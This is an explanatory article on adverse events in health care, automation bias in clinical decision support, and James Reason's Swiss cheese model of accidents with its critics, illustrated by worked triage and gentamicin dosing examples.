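# Human factors and adverse events in clinical decision support and automation

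## Adverse events, decision support and human factors

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, a warning, a score or a priority for a particular patient. Hospitals and clinics use it to check prescriptions, identify patients who may be about to deteriorate, rank people in a queue and help read scans. Most of it is meant to prevent harm, but it also changes how its users work, and some of those changes can cause harm. A doctor may stop looking for problems that the software has not flagged, or may dismiss a correct warning after many useless ones. Research on these effects draws on patient safety, which studies how health care injures people, and human factors, which studies how people fit with their tools, tasks and organisations.

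### Harm, error and near misses

An adverse event is harm to a patient caused by health care rather than by the underlying disease. An error is defined by what someone did, whatever the outcome. In *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*, a vocabulary for the World Health Organization, Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues (2009) define an error as failing to carry out a plan as intended or using a wrong plan. One earlier survey had found 17 definitions of error and 14 of adverse event, so they had reason to want agreed terms.

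Penicillin shows how the two come apart. Suppose a doctor prescribes it to a patient whose record lists an allergy to it. The patient may take the drug and have no reaction at all, a case that the glossary of the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, puts down to good fortune. That is an error without harm. Now suppose another patient, with no history of allergy, needs penicillin, receives the right dose and reacts badly. This patient has suffered an adverse event, and nobody made an error. (A second dose for the same patient a year later would be a different matter.)

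If a pharmacist had spotted the allergy and stopped the first prescription, the incident would have been a near miss. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, uses the term whenever a patient escapes harm, whether through early detection or luck. But Runciman and colleagues limit it to incidents that never reached the patient, and call the swallowed but harmless dose a "no harm incident". The narrower definition suits the study of software better because it distinguishes a defence that worked from one that failed without harming the patient.

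### How common preventable harm is

*The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported at least one preventable adverse event in 6.8% of 2,809 randomly selected admissions to eleven Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Trained nurses searched the records for triggers, which are entries that earlier research had linked to adverse events, such as an order for an opioid antidote. Physicians then reviewed the suspect admissions and decided whether an adverse event had occurred, how serious it was and whether it was preventable. According to a summary from NEJM, they counted unintended physical injuries from medical care that led to extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or to death.

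The physicians found 978 adverse events in 23.6% of admissions and judged 222 of them preventable. Serious preventable events occurred in 1.0% of admissions. Drugs accounted for 39% of all events, more than surgery and other procedures did.

The 6.8% from Massachusetts is close to the figure from a larger body of evidence. *Prevalence, severity, and nature of preventable patient harm across medical care settings* (Panagioti, Khan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 70 studies covering 337,025 patients and found a rate of 6%, rising to 18% in intensive care. The two sources differ more on the share of harm that is preventable, which was about half in the pooled studies and under a quarter in Massachusetts. Some of that gap may be real, but some probably comes from differences in reviewers' judgments. According to PSNet, even highly trained reviewers usually reach only moderate agreement on whether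 an adverse event took place. Ideas of what is preventable also change with medical practice. For example, after a published routine had cut bloodstream infections from central lines, a reviewer might reasonably begin to call every such infection preventable.

The amount of harm a study finds also depends on its counting rules. Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026), in the reporting guideline *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, explain that the Global Trigger Tool, a widely used method of record review, does not count harm from things that staff failed to do. Under that rule, a patient who gets no antibiotics for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) might not be counted. This is a serious gap for triage software. When a tool ranks a very ill patient too low, the harm comes from late or missing treatment, so a study that leaves out omissions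 could miss most of it. Diagnosis's share of harm also depends on what is counted. In the pooled studies, it made up 9% of all harm but 16% of preventable harm.

### What the clinician sees

Decision support systems differ considerably in how they work. Older systems follow rules written by people and behave predictably. Newer ones learn patterns from large numbers of past cases, and Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) note in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that it can be hard to explain a particular output in terms of the training data. For the person using the software, the more practical differences are what appears on the screen and how much work is left to do.

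A prescribing alert is a message that interrupts an order, typically to warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a clash between two drugs. The prescriber must decide whether the warning applies to the patient, then change the order, cancel it or override the alert. The prescriber remains responsible for every danger that the rules do not cover. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how early alerting systems relied on fixed rules and thresholds, and often needed a human decision in complex or unforeseen cases.

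A risk score is a number or coloured band that software calculates from observations and test results to show, for example, the chance that a patient on the ward is developing sepsis. Someone still has to decide what to do, which includes going to the bedside, looking for another explanation of a high score, and noticing when a patient with a low score looks ill.

A triage tool suggests how urgently a patient or an image needs attention. In an emergency department, it usually suggests one of five levels. The nurse is supposed to treat that level as a starting point by talking to the patient, raising the level if the patient looks worse than the recorded answers suggest, and checking again if the wait is long.

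In radiology, triage software often reorders the reading list, for example by moving scans with a suspected brain bleed to the top. It changes only the order, so the radiologist must still read every scan with the same care, even though a position at the bottom now suggests that nothing much is wrong.

Other imaging software marks suspicious areas on the image with an outline or a patch of colour. The reader then has to judge each mark and search the rest of the image as if there were no marks. Patches of colour can also be part of a "saliency map", which Challen and colleagues describe as highlighting the parts of an image that contributed most to the software's conclusion. Such a map helps the reader check the conclusion but does not outline the disease.

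The reader's task is least defined when the output is a written answer from a language model, which is software that produces text in reply to a question or instruction. The answer may be a summary of the notes, a list of possible diagnoses or a treatment plan. An alert can be right or wrong in only a few ways, but a page of prose may contain one error among many correct sentences, or omit a crucial fact even though every sentence is correct. The clinician has to check the answer against the record and medical knowledge, and doing that properly can take about as long as writing it unaided.

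In every case, somebody is supposed to form their own judgement rather than simply repeat the software's. Automation bias is the use of automated advice as a substitute for searching for and weighing information oneself. According to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a legal commentary on guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in 2026, the agency warns that this bias can lead clinicians to rely too much on software, especially when time is short.

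### Counting the errors of a tool and of its user

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people come to an emergency department, 100 of them need urgent care, and a triage tool classifies each person as urgent or not urgent.

| | Patient needs urgent care | Patient does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool ranks as urgent | 90 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 270 |
| Tool ranks as not urgent | 10 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 730 |
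| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. A false negative is a patient with the condition whom the tool does not flag, and a false positive is a patient without it whom the tool flags.

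How often the flags a nurse sees are correct depends on prevalence as well as on the tool's sensitivity and specificity. In the table, one in three flagged patients needs urgent care. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients needed urgent care, the same tool would flag 9 of them along with 198 others, and about one flag in 23 would be correct. Prevalence can also change while a system is in use. Challen and colleagues cite software for predicting acute kidney injury that gave more false positives over the years as the condition became less common.

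Under-triage is ranking a patient as less urgent than the case warrants, and over-triage is ranking a patient as more urgent. The tool under-triages the 10 false negatives and over-triages the 180 false positives. Published rates need careful reading because authors divide by different totals. Those 180 patients are 20% of all non-urgent patients and 67% of those the tool flagged, and either figure may appear as "the over-triage rate".

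So far these are the tool's mistakes. Omission and commission errors belong to the person using it. In patient safety generally, an omission is any failure to do the right thing and a commission is any wrong act. Research on automation uses the words more narrowly: an omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the tool did not flag it, and a commission error is acting on advice from the tool that is wrong. Say the nurse notices that 4 of the 10 false negatives look very ill and moves them up. The other 6 become omission errors. Say the nurse also rejects 60 of the 180 false alarms and goes along with 120, which become commission errors. (The line blurs a little when a tool gives every patient a level, since accepting a level that is too low is also a way of following bad advice. Such cases fit better with omissions, because the patient goes without something.)

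The nurse can also err by overruling the tool when it is right. If this happens with 5 of the 90 true positives, the department under-triages 11 urgent patients, one more than if it had always followed the tool.

Whether a triage tool has helped depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose nurses working alone would have under-triaged 20 patients and over-triaged 90, but with the tool they under-triage 11 and over-triage 120. Total errors rise from 110 to 131, yet many clinicians would accept this because missing an urgent patient is usually much worse than hurrying one who could have waited. Doctors already make similar trade-offs. Challen and colleagues cite a comparison in which dermatologists over-diagnosed cancer in pigmented moles, which lowers their measured accuracy but protects their patients. However, the 30 extra over-triaged patients make others wait longer. This is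 an error shift, meaning a change in who makes errors, what kind they make, when they make them or who is harmed, as distinct from a change in the number of errors.

### Human factors

The nurse's choices in that example depend on how busy the department is, how the screen presents the level, how often the tool has been wrong that week and whether anyone has to explain an override, as well as on skill and diligence. The discipline of human factors, also called ergonomics, studies these influences. Its practitioners watch people at work, break tasks into steps, run simulations and investigate accidents, and they tend to treat a mistake that many competent people make as evidence about the design.

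Human factors research developed around aircraft. During the Second World War, pilots repeatedly retracted the wheels after landing safely, when they meant to retract the wing flaps, because the two controls were close together and felt alike. Training did little to prevent this mistake, but giving the levers different shapes worked. In 1947 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones examined 460 accounts of "pilot error" in the use of controls and found that the most common error was confusing one control with another.

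The nuclear industry learned a different lesson, about people who supervise automatic systems instead of controlling them by hand. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. A light in the control room showed only that the command to close the valve had been sent, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. Accidents like this shaped the work of the psychologist James Reason, who distinguished active failures, which are unsafe acts by frontline workers, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers leave in a system.

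Health care took up these ideas late. Panagioti and colleagues date the rapid growth of patient-safety research to the years after *To Err Is Human*, an American report published in 1999. Evidence on decision support now comes from several kinds of study, each with its own limits. Mathematical models can show who must wait longer when other patients move up a queue, if the assumptions about the queue hold. In experiments, clinicians judge prepared cases with advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong, which measures reliance precisely but puts no real patient at risk. Researchers have also tested triage tools on written cases and in working services, and have observed prescribing systems in daily use, where the right answer is often harder to establish. Incident investigations reconstruct single failures in detail but cannot give a rate, because nobody counts the days on which the same weakness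 did no harm. The question for all these studies is whether the tool removes errors or shifts them to someone else, and if so, to whom.

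## Reason's theory of active failures and latent conditions

James Reason, who taught at the University of Manchester, first studied motion sickness and sensory disorientation, then everyday absent-mindedness, and later tried to explain industrial disasters. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of his accident models, quotes the definition of error from his book *Human Error* (1990). It covers any planned series of mental or physical actions that fails to achieve what the person intended, unless chance caused the failure. The World Health Organization's terms are similar, covering both plans carried out badly and plans that were wrong. Reason's definition does not require harm, but it does require intention, so it applies only to someone who has a plan and is awkward to use when the wrong answer comes from software.

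### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

A slip is an action that does not go as planned. Reason became interested in slips in the early 1970s, when he was making tea while a noisy cat demanded food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. The error was hardly random, since the two tasks were similar and he was doing both at once. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (Reason, 2008) gives the medical example of a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. Reason estimated that about 40% of absent-minded slips happen because a familiar routine takes over from the intended action. A nurse interviewed for *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* described what looks like this kind of slip. A patient who had taken co-codamol (codeine with paracetamol) since admission had just changed to plain codeine. The nurse saw the new drug but was busy,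 remembered the old one and gave that.

A lapse is a failure of memory, such as when a nurse forgets a dose and gives it late. In triage, a nurse might plan to recheck a waiting patient after half an hour, then forget while dealing with an ambulance arrival.

With a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong. Reason divided mistakes by how the person arrived at the plan. A rule-based mistake can come from using a good rule in the wrong place, as when a GP in a flu epidemic takes a feverish child for another flu case and misses meningitis. It can also come from using a bad rule or from neglecting a good one. His prescribing example is a physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease. A knowledge-based mistake happens when the person has no suitable rule and must work something out, or simply does not know enough. Here Reason's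 example is a junior doctor who does not realise that kidney patients need an adjusted dose at all. (The line is thin. That doctor may well have been applying the rule for ordinary patients, which would make the mistake rule-based.)

A violation is a deliberate departure from a procedure, usually with no wish to cause harm. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, another chapter from 2008, Reason described several kinds, including habitual short cuts, violations for thrills, and one-off acts in strange circumstances. The kind most relevant to hospitals is the necessary violation, which people commit because they cannot do the job otherwise. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. But some couplings were so short that a shunter could fasten them only when the buffers were compressed, so the men stood between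 the wagons, and every year some of them died. A clinical equivalent would be a doctor entering a guess for a patient's weight because nobody can weigh the patient and the prescribing software will not release an urgent drug without a figure.

Researchers who apply these classes to real errors find that they overlap. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* placed some errors in more than one class and added a class for communication failures. It calls Reason's model the most common one for sorting the causes of prescribing errors. Of the errors that nurses described in the mental health hospital, 16 involved slips or lapses, five involved mistakes of either kind, and one involved a violation. These counts probably understate mistakes, because people can describe only the errors they have noticed. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's warning that mistakes are much harder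 to detect than slips and can go unnoticed for long periods.

Software also has difficulty catching errors that begin with a wrong diagnosis. A dose check can catch an order for 5 milligrams where 0.5 is normal, because the dose is unusual whatever the doctor was thinking. But if the doctor makes the wrong diagnosis and orders the correct dose of the wrong drug, the check finds nothing unusual.

### The person approach and the system approach

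Reason believed that most organisations respond badly to unsafe acts. In *Human error*, a 2000 article in the *BMJ*, he called the usual response the person approach. Managers who take it blame errors on forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness, and try to make staff behave more consistently through posters, extra procedures, retraining and discipline. Those who take the system approach expect errors even in the best organisations and see them as consequences of earlier conditions. After an accident, they ask how and why the defences failed.

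Reason preferred the system approach for two main reasons. First, the best people often make the worst mistakes, partly because they try new techniques and supervise others while doing their own work. Second, errors recur in patterns regardless of who is on duty. British studies of trains passing signals at danger found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large share of cases, which suggests that those signals were badly placed or hard to see, problems that retraining drivers would not fix. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason (1997) concluded that most effective remedies are more the job of technical managers and regulators than of psychologists, because the remedies concern the conditions in which people work.

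Staff can also prevent accidents. Air traffic control and nuclear aircraft carriers have few accidents for the risks they run, and Reason counted their people's ability to adapt to changing events among the most important safeguards. A triage nurse who moves a grey, sweating patient up the queue despite a low score is adapting in this way.

### Defences, holes and the path of an accident

Defences are central to the system approach. Some are technical, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others depend on people or procedures. Reason compared them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice stops the hazard. Harm usually occurs only when holes in many slices briefly line up.

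In an invented example, a hospital's prescribing software helps doctors order gentamicin, an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys and can damage them if it builds up. The software fills in a default dose, checks the order against a table of maximum doses by level of kidney function, and later warns the ward nurse if blood tests suggest that the kidneys are working poorly.

On a Friday night, an elderly woman with weak kidneys arrives with a serious infection. The hazard is that the standard dose would be dangerous for her. The doctor, who has several other patients waiting, accepts the default dose. The software checks the order against an outdated table that allows too high a dose for her level of kidney function, so no warning appears. A pharmacist would normally review the order, but the pharmacists have gone home until Monday. On Sunday the software shows the nurse a warning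 about the patient's blood tests. The nurse, who has closed dozens of false warnings that weekend, closes this one too, and the woman's kidneys fail.

These holes stay open for different lengths of time. The one left by the pharmacist's absence opens on Friday evening and closes on Monday morning. The doctor's might last only as long as the rush, while the hole in the table remains until someone updates it. If the same woman had arrived on a Tuesday, the pharmacist would probably have stopped the order and nobody would have learned about the hole in the table.

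Some of these holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. Their effect on the defences is usually immediate and brief. The others come from latent conditions, which can lie dormant for years. Reason traced these conditions to decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers.

According to Reason, latent conditions have two kinds of effect. They provoke errors in the workplace through time pressure, fatigue, understaffing and poor equipment, for example, and they create lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as untrustworthy alarms and unworkable procedures. One decision can have both effects. If the hospital sets the kidney warning to go off at the slightest change in a blood test, most of the warnings will be false, which makes them a weak defence. They will also interrupt the nurse all weekend,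 which makes slips and lapses in other tasks more likely.

Reason put no numbers on the slices, but a hypothetical example shows why a latent condition that affects several of them is so dangerous. Suppose an order must pass three checks and each check misses 10% of bad orders. If the misses are unrelated, all three checks fail together once in 1,000 bad orders. Suppose instead that a tenth of bad orders arrive on understaffed days, when each check misses 55%, and that each misses only 5% on other days. Each check still misses 10% on average, so an audit that tested each one separately would find no difference. But all three now fail together about 17 times in 1,000, almost always on the understaffed days.

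### Resident pathogens

In 1988, before he introduced the Swiss cheese model, Reason compared hidden weaknesses in a system to resident pathogens, which live in the body and cause disease only in combination with something else, such as stress or a toxin. Larouzee and Le Coze list the hypotheses he drew from this comparison. The more pathogens a system contains, the more likely an accident is. Complex systems can contain more of them, although a simple system with poor defences is more vulnerable to the ones it has. People in senior positions have more opportunity to create them. Investigators can find pathogens before an accident, whereas active failures are hard to predict.

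By this reasoning, a new decision support tool is a defence that also introduces new pathogens, because it makes the system more complex. It also gives its designers the kind of reach that Reason attributed to senior managers, since a wrong default may affect every hospital that buys the software, while a doctor's choice of the wrong dose harms one patient.

The last hypothesis has the most practical importance. Reason (1990) explained it in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* with a distinction between types and tokens, which he credited to Patrick Hudson of the University of Leiden. A type is a general failing, such as poor training, and its tokens are the particular problems that follow from it. In the invented hospital, a pharmacist could compare the dose table with current guidance at any time, and correcting it would prevent every overdose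 it would otherwise have let through, but nobody could have predicted that this particular nurse would close the warning that Sunday. In the *BMJ* article, Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many one swats, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

Reason wrote that the pathogen metaphor was "far from being a workable theory" and that its terms were still too vague. An older theory, that some people are prone to accidents, had failed because researchers found that the people with the most accidents kept changing and that attempts to identify an accident-prone personality were mostly unsuccessful. Reason thought the pathogen metaphor would fail too if people could recognise latent failures only after an accident. It needed general warning signs that investigators could measure beforehand and then connect with accident rates in many kinds of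 system.

In 1990, Reason drew on an analysis by the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which had identified 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. The institute classed 52% of the causes as human performance problems and 33% as design deficiencies. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total, and that most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions by managers.

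The 8% depends heavily on how one sorts the causes. "Failure to follow procedures" made up 16% of human performance problems, or about 8% of all root causes, which matches that figure. "Lack of knowledge or training" made up another 18% of human performance problems, and counting it as the operators' contribution too would roughly double their share. The figures also come from investigations after the event, and Larouzee and Le Coze report Reason's view that deeper investigations find more latent factors. The figures therefore support the claim that latent failures are common, but they do not show that anyone could have found those failures in time.

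### How the model changed

Several people contributed to the picture of slices and holes. Reason met John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, at a conference in 1981. In 1987, while Reason was struggling with the book, they sketched the first version on a paper napkin in a pub. Reason told Larouzee and Le Coze that Wreathall drew the overlapping planes and he himself added the holes. The planes represented the parts of any productive organisation, from senior decision makers through line managers, working conditions and the work itself to the defences. Nuclear engineers already practised "defence in depth", which means putting several independent barriers between a hazard and the public, and the drawing extended that idea to managers and their decisions.

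The Swiss cheese comparison was a later addition, suggested in the early 1990s by Rob Lee, who headed Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation. *The absent-minded professor who made a safer world*, from Flight Safety Australia, quotes Reason as saying, "I am indebted to him, because I love the name." Reason simplified the picture for the *BMJ* in 2000 because he expected doctors to know less about human factors than people in aviation or nuclear power.

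Reason's early papers refer to latent "failures" or "errors", but by 1997 he had switched to latent "conditions" on Wreathall's advice. Wreathall pointed out that a decision can leave a weakness in a system without being an error. For example, a hospital with money for only one weekend pharmacist may sensibly assign that person to intensive care. The general wards are then less well protected every weekend, though it would be hard to say that anyone made a bad decision.

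Reason also dropped the idea that an accident needs an unsafe act at the front line. A 1993 version of his model added a separate arrow leading straight from managers' decisions to the defences. Larouzee and Le Coze say that he added it after reading many accident reports, including those on the space shuttle *Challenger*. By 2008 he was writing that unsafe acts by frontline staff are common in accidents but "not essential". The outdated dose table could cause an accident without one. If the doctor looks up the patient's kidney function and takes the dose from the table, as hospital policy requires, and the pharmacist checks the order against the same table, both have followed the procedure. The patient still receives an overdose, because the pharmacist's check relies on the same outdated table as the doctor's order.

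### Sorting the failures of one tool

The theory's usefulness depends partly on whether people can apply its categories consistently. The following is a first attempt to sort five features of the gentamicin case into those categories.

| Feature | Class | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Warning threshold set too low | Latent | Produces so many false warnings that nurses stop trusting them |
| Outdated dose table | Latent | Leaves a lasting hole in the automatic check |
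| Default dose | Latent | Makes the standard dose the easiest one to order |
| Understaffed shift | Usually latent | Leaves staff less time for every check |
| Nurse's dismissal of the warning | Active | Removes the last defence for one patient |

If the person who set the threshold meant to type 2.0 but typed 1.2, that was a slip, and slips are unsafe acts. It is still a latent condition because Reason defined latent conditions by their timing, as present in the system well before any recognisable accident sequence begins. Whether something is a slip or a mistake is therefore a separate question from whether it is active or latent. If a nurse in charge turned the warnings off at two in the morning and a patient was harmed an hour later, the same kind of act would be an active failure.

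The dose table may have been correct when the hospital installed it, but then the guidance changed and nobody updated the table. Because there may be no single act or decision to blame, "condition" describes this better than "failure".

Choosing a default dose that suits most patients is reasonable, but it creates a latent condition for patients with weak kidneys. Accepting that default for the woman on Friday night was an active failure. It was also a commission error, because the doctor acted on wrong advice. It was a lapse if the doctor meant to reduce the dose and forgot, or a mistake if the doctor thought the dose was right.

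Whether an understaffed shift counts as a latent condition depends on why it was short of staff. If managers routinely schedule too few nurses, the shortage is latent. If two nurses fell ill that afternoon, it is closer to what Reason called a local trigger, a category that included active failures, technical faults and unusual conditions. Even then, having no arrangement for cover would be a latent condition.

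The nurse's dismissal of the warning is an active failure, but it could belong to almost any of the classes. It was a slip if the nurse meant to open the warning and pressed the wrong button. It was a rule-based mistake if the nurse thought, "These are nearly always false," and so applied a usually sound rule in the wrong place. It was a necessary violation if hospital policy required a bedside check after every warning and there was no time for one. Each case would call for a different remedy, such as moving the button, raising the threshold or changing the staffing. Threatening the nurse with discipline would probably do little in any of them. Reason argued that people break rules when the benefits are immediate and the drawbacks seem remote, and that managers gain more by making the rule workable than by raising the penalty.

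Lack of knowledge can be hard to classify as an active failure or a latent condition, even for professional reviewers. *Prevalence, contributing factors, and interventions to reduce medication errors*, a review of studies in outpatient care, applied Reason's model to 22 studies that reported causes. It found latent conditions in 20 of them and active failures in 15, but it counted inadequate training or knowledge as latent. In Reason's own example, a junior doctor who did not know about kidney doses made a knowledge-based mistake, which is an active failure. Both classifications can fit if the wrong prescription is the active failure and the poor training behind it is the latent condition. But a reviewer who has only a line saying "lack of knowledge" must pick one, and the counts partly reflect that choice.

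### Whether a wrong output is an active failure

The list leaves out the wrong output itself, such as a triage tool giving a very ill patient a low priority or a dose check passing an overdose. It is not obvious how to classify such an output in Reason's theory.

By Reason's definitions, a wrong output from software cannot be an active failure, because active failures are errors and violations by people, and software has no intentions to fall short of. The nearest category in his 1990 paper is the technical fault, which he listed alongside active failures as a possible local trigger. That category fits some cases where something has broken, such as when a damaged cable corrupts a blood result on its way to the software and the software then calculates the wrong score.

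In most cases nothing has broken. The dose check worked as its designers intended, but it used an old table, a latent condition that let the overdose through. Tools that learn from past cases can also have latent conditions, though these are less obvious. The hypothetical triage tool in the previous section had a sensitivity of 90%, so it missed 10 of every 100 urgent patients, and a hospital could have known this before buying it. Accepting that miss rate created a latent condition, but the decision may still have been right, since nurses working alone would have missed more.

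For prevention, it makes more sense to treat a tool's error rate as a latent condition and keep "active failure" for what people do with the output. A hospital can measure how often a language model produces wrong sentences by testing it on old cases, but it cannot do much in advance about any single one. The tool's own errors do resemble active failures in some ways. When a tool ranks patients and nobody reviews the ranking, its output affects the patient as directly as a nurse's decision would. The resemblance is stronger for language models, because the same question may get a correct answer one day and a wrong one the next, with no faulty line in a table to point to. A particular wrong sentence is therefore about as hard to foresee as a particular human slip.

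That choice can mislead an investigation when something goes wrong. Suppose the tool ranks an urgent patient as routine and the nurse accepts the ranking. An investigator who looks only for unsafe acts will find the nurse's omission error and may stop there. The incident report will then describe a human failure, even though the hospital knew when it bought the tool that it would misrank one urgent patient in ten.

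## Objections to the Swiss cheese model and rival theories of accidents

An investigator who stops at the nurse's omission error relies on a theory of accidents, perhaps without knowing it. In *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, written for radiotherapy staff, Wong and Pawlicki (2025) explain that the assumptions in such a theory shape how people investigate and therefore what they find. Reason's Swiss cheese model is the best-known theory in health care, and its critics think it misdirects investigators. Most attack the simple drawing in his 2000 *BMJ* article. Larouzee and Le Coze defend him partly by arguing that his other versions showed more.

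### A straight line through the slices

The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel sorts accident models into three classes. In simple linear models, events follow one another in a fixed order, and removing one of them prevents the accident. In complex linear models, which include the Swiss cheese model, latent conditions and unsafe acts combine along a line, and the remedy is stronger defences. In systemic models, causes and effects act on each other. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker adds that people who picture a system as separate parts may check the quality of each part without looking at the whole.

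Feedback is the main thing a linear model of accidents leaves out. Wong and Pawlicki give an example in which frontline staff act unsafely partly because a procedure is flawed, while managers keep the procedure partly because staff do not report the problems it causes. The same could happen with the kidney warning in the invented gentamicin case. Nurses close the warnings because most are false. Closing one takes only a second, so nobody complains. The team that set the low threshold therefore assumes that all is well and leaves it unchanged, and nurses keep getting false warnings to dismiss.

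Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the model is systemic because it covers the whole organisation, including senior managers. They also point to a 1995 version with double-headed arrows for feedback, although Reason soon abandoned it and they know of no later work that used it. The related complaint that the picture is static is weaker, since Reason's holes open, close and move. Linear models are also useful because non-linear ones may be poor at showing the order of events, as Bracco and Ivaldi (2023) note in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide...*. Still, an investigator who works only from the *BMJ* drawing could easily miss the loop that kept the threshold low.

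### Dominoes

Larouzee and Le Coze quote Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as calling the Swiss cheese model "simply another version of Heinrich's Domino Model". In the 1930s, the American safety writer Herbert Heinrich compared an injury to the last of five falling dominoes. The first four were ancestry and social environment, a fault in the person, an unsafe act or hazard, and the accident. Leveson (2020) argues in *Safety III* that the two models differ only in how people draw them, because in both, each failure is necessary and sufficient for the next.

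The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputes this in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023). He explains that a failed barrier in Reason's model is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, because the next barrier normally holds. In a row of dominoes, by contrast, the fall of the first tile is enough to bring down the rest. In the gentamicin case, the software would have warned the doctor if the dose table had been up to date, but the outdated table did not cause the pharmacists' absence that weekend.

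Leveson also objects that the model puts too much weight on errors by operators. Hopkins replies that the model fits the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*, although no unsafe act by either crew contributed to them.

Hopkins is more convincing than Leveson on the comparison to dominoes. Leveson also objects that the model assumes independent barriers, which is hard to reconcile with that comparison because falling dominoes are completely dependent on one another. For clinical software, though, independence is the more serious issue.

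### Counting the clinician as a second defence

Hopkins writes that if barriers are independent and each rarely fails, they will almost never all fail together. He concedes that real barriers are often not fully independent, but says the model is not to blame. That is fair, because Reason's model includes latent conditions that can weaken several defences at once. But drawing the defences as separate slices encourages people to treat every added check as independent of the others.

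Wong and Pawlicki distinguish two ways a second check can fail along with the first. In a common-cause failure, a single cause, such as time pressure on every physicist in a busy radiotherapy clinic, defeats both checks. In a common-mode failure, both checks fail in the same way, perhaps for different reasons. One physicist might miss an item because of time pressure, and another might miss it because of a confusing screen.

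A hypothetical triage tool shows how much this matters. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients with emergencies, the tool misses 10% and a clinician working alone misses 20%. Assume for now that the clinician accepts every correct warning, so an emergency goes unrecognised only if both miss it.

| | Independent checks | Dependent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies the tool misses | 100 | 100 |
| Share of those the clinician also misses | 20% | 60% |
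| Emergencies both miss | 20 (2%) | 60 (6%) |

The chance that both the tool and the clinician miss an emergency is the tool's miss rate multiplied by the clinician's miss rate *among the cases the tool missed*. The clinician's overall miss rate can be substituted only if the two checks are independent. Using it here would predict 20 unrecognised emergencies when there would be 60.

Dependence between the tool's misses and the clinician's can arise in two ways. Some patients are hard for everyone to assess, such as an elderly person whose heart attack causes nausea but no chest pain, and a clinician might miss 60% of the patients the tool missed even without seeing its output. Alternatively, the clinician would have caught most of these patients alone but looked less carefully after seeing "not urgent" on the screen. For patients who are hard for everyone, the second check needs different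 information, such as a blood test or a repeat examination an hour later. If the tool's output makes clinicians less careful, they could make a judgement before seeing it. A hospital can find out which explanation applies by giving clinicians the same missed cases with and without the tool's output.

A clinician who has already seen the tool's answer should therefore count as only a partial second defence. In the dependent example, the clinician catches 40% of the emergencies the tool missed, rather than 80%. Together they still miss fewer emergencies than the tool would alone (6% compared with 10%), but this assumes that the clinician never rejects a correct warning. If the clinician rejected 5% of the 900 correct warnings, 45 more emergencies would go unrecognised, making 105 in all, slightly more than the 100 the tool would miss alone. A safety case that lists "clinician review" as a defence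 should give the clinician's miss rate on cases the tool gets wrong and the rate at which clinicians reject the tool's answer when it is right.

### What the slices and holes mean

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who worked on aviation accidents, complained that investigators could not tell from Reason's model what the holes were in a real case. To give them practical guidance, Shappell and Wiegmann developed HFACS, a classification system that sorts findings into unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences.

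*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) suggests that even people who know the model disagree about what its drawing shows. Perneger surveyed people at a conference on health-care quality and on related websites, showing them the *BMJ* drawing without its labels. All 85 people in the analysis said they were very or quite familiar with the model. They ticked the statements they agreed with, and Perneger scored 23 of the statements against his own reading of Reason.

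| Statement consistent with the model | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| A slice is a barrier that protects patients from harm | 72% |
| A hole is a weakness in defences | 64% |
| A hole is a latent error | 33% |
| A hole is an unsafe act | 20% |
| The arrow is the path from hazard to patient harm | 48% |
| An active error is one of the holes | 31% |
| Plugging a hole makes the system safer | 89% |
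| Adding a slice makes the system safer | 32% |

Respondents to Perneger's survey about the Swiss cheese model scored an average of 15.3 out of 23, against 11.5 for someone guessing at random. This score overstates their understanding, because Perneger counted an unticked wrong statement as a correct answer, so someone who ticked nothing would have scored 12. Respondents ticked fewer than half of the 11 statements he considered right. Those who said they knew the model very well scored no better than the rest, and 89% of all respondents called it very or quite useful.

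The respondents were volunteers and nobody had validated the questionnaire, so the percentages are rough. Only a third thought that adding a slice would make care safer. Doubting this was counted as a wrong answer, which is debatable because checks can fail together.

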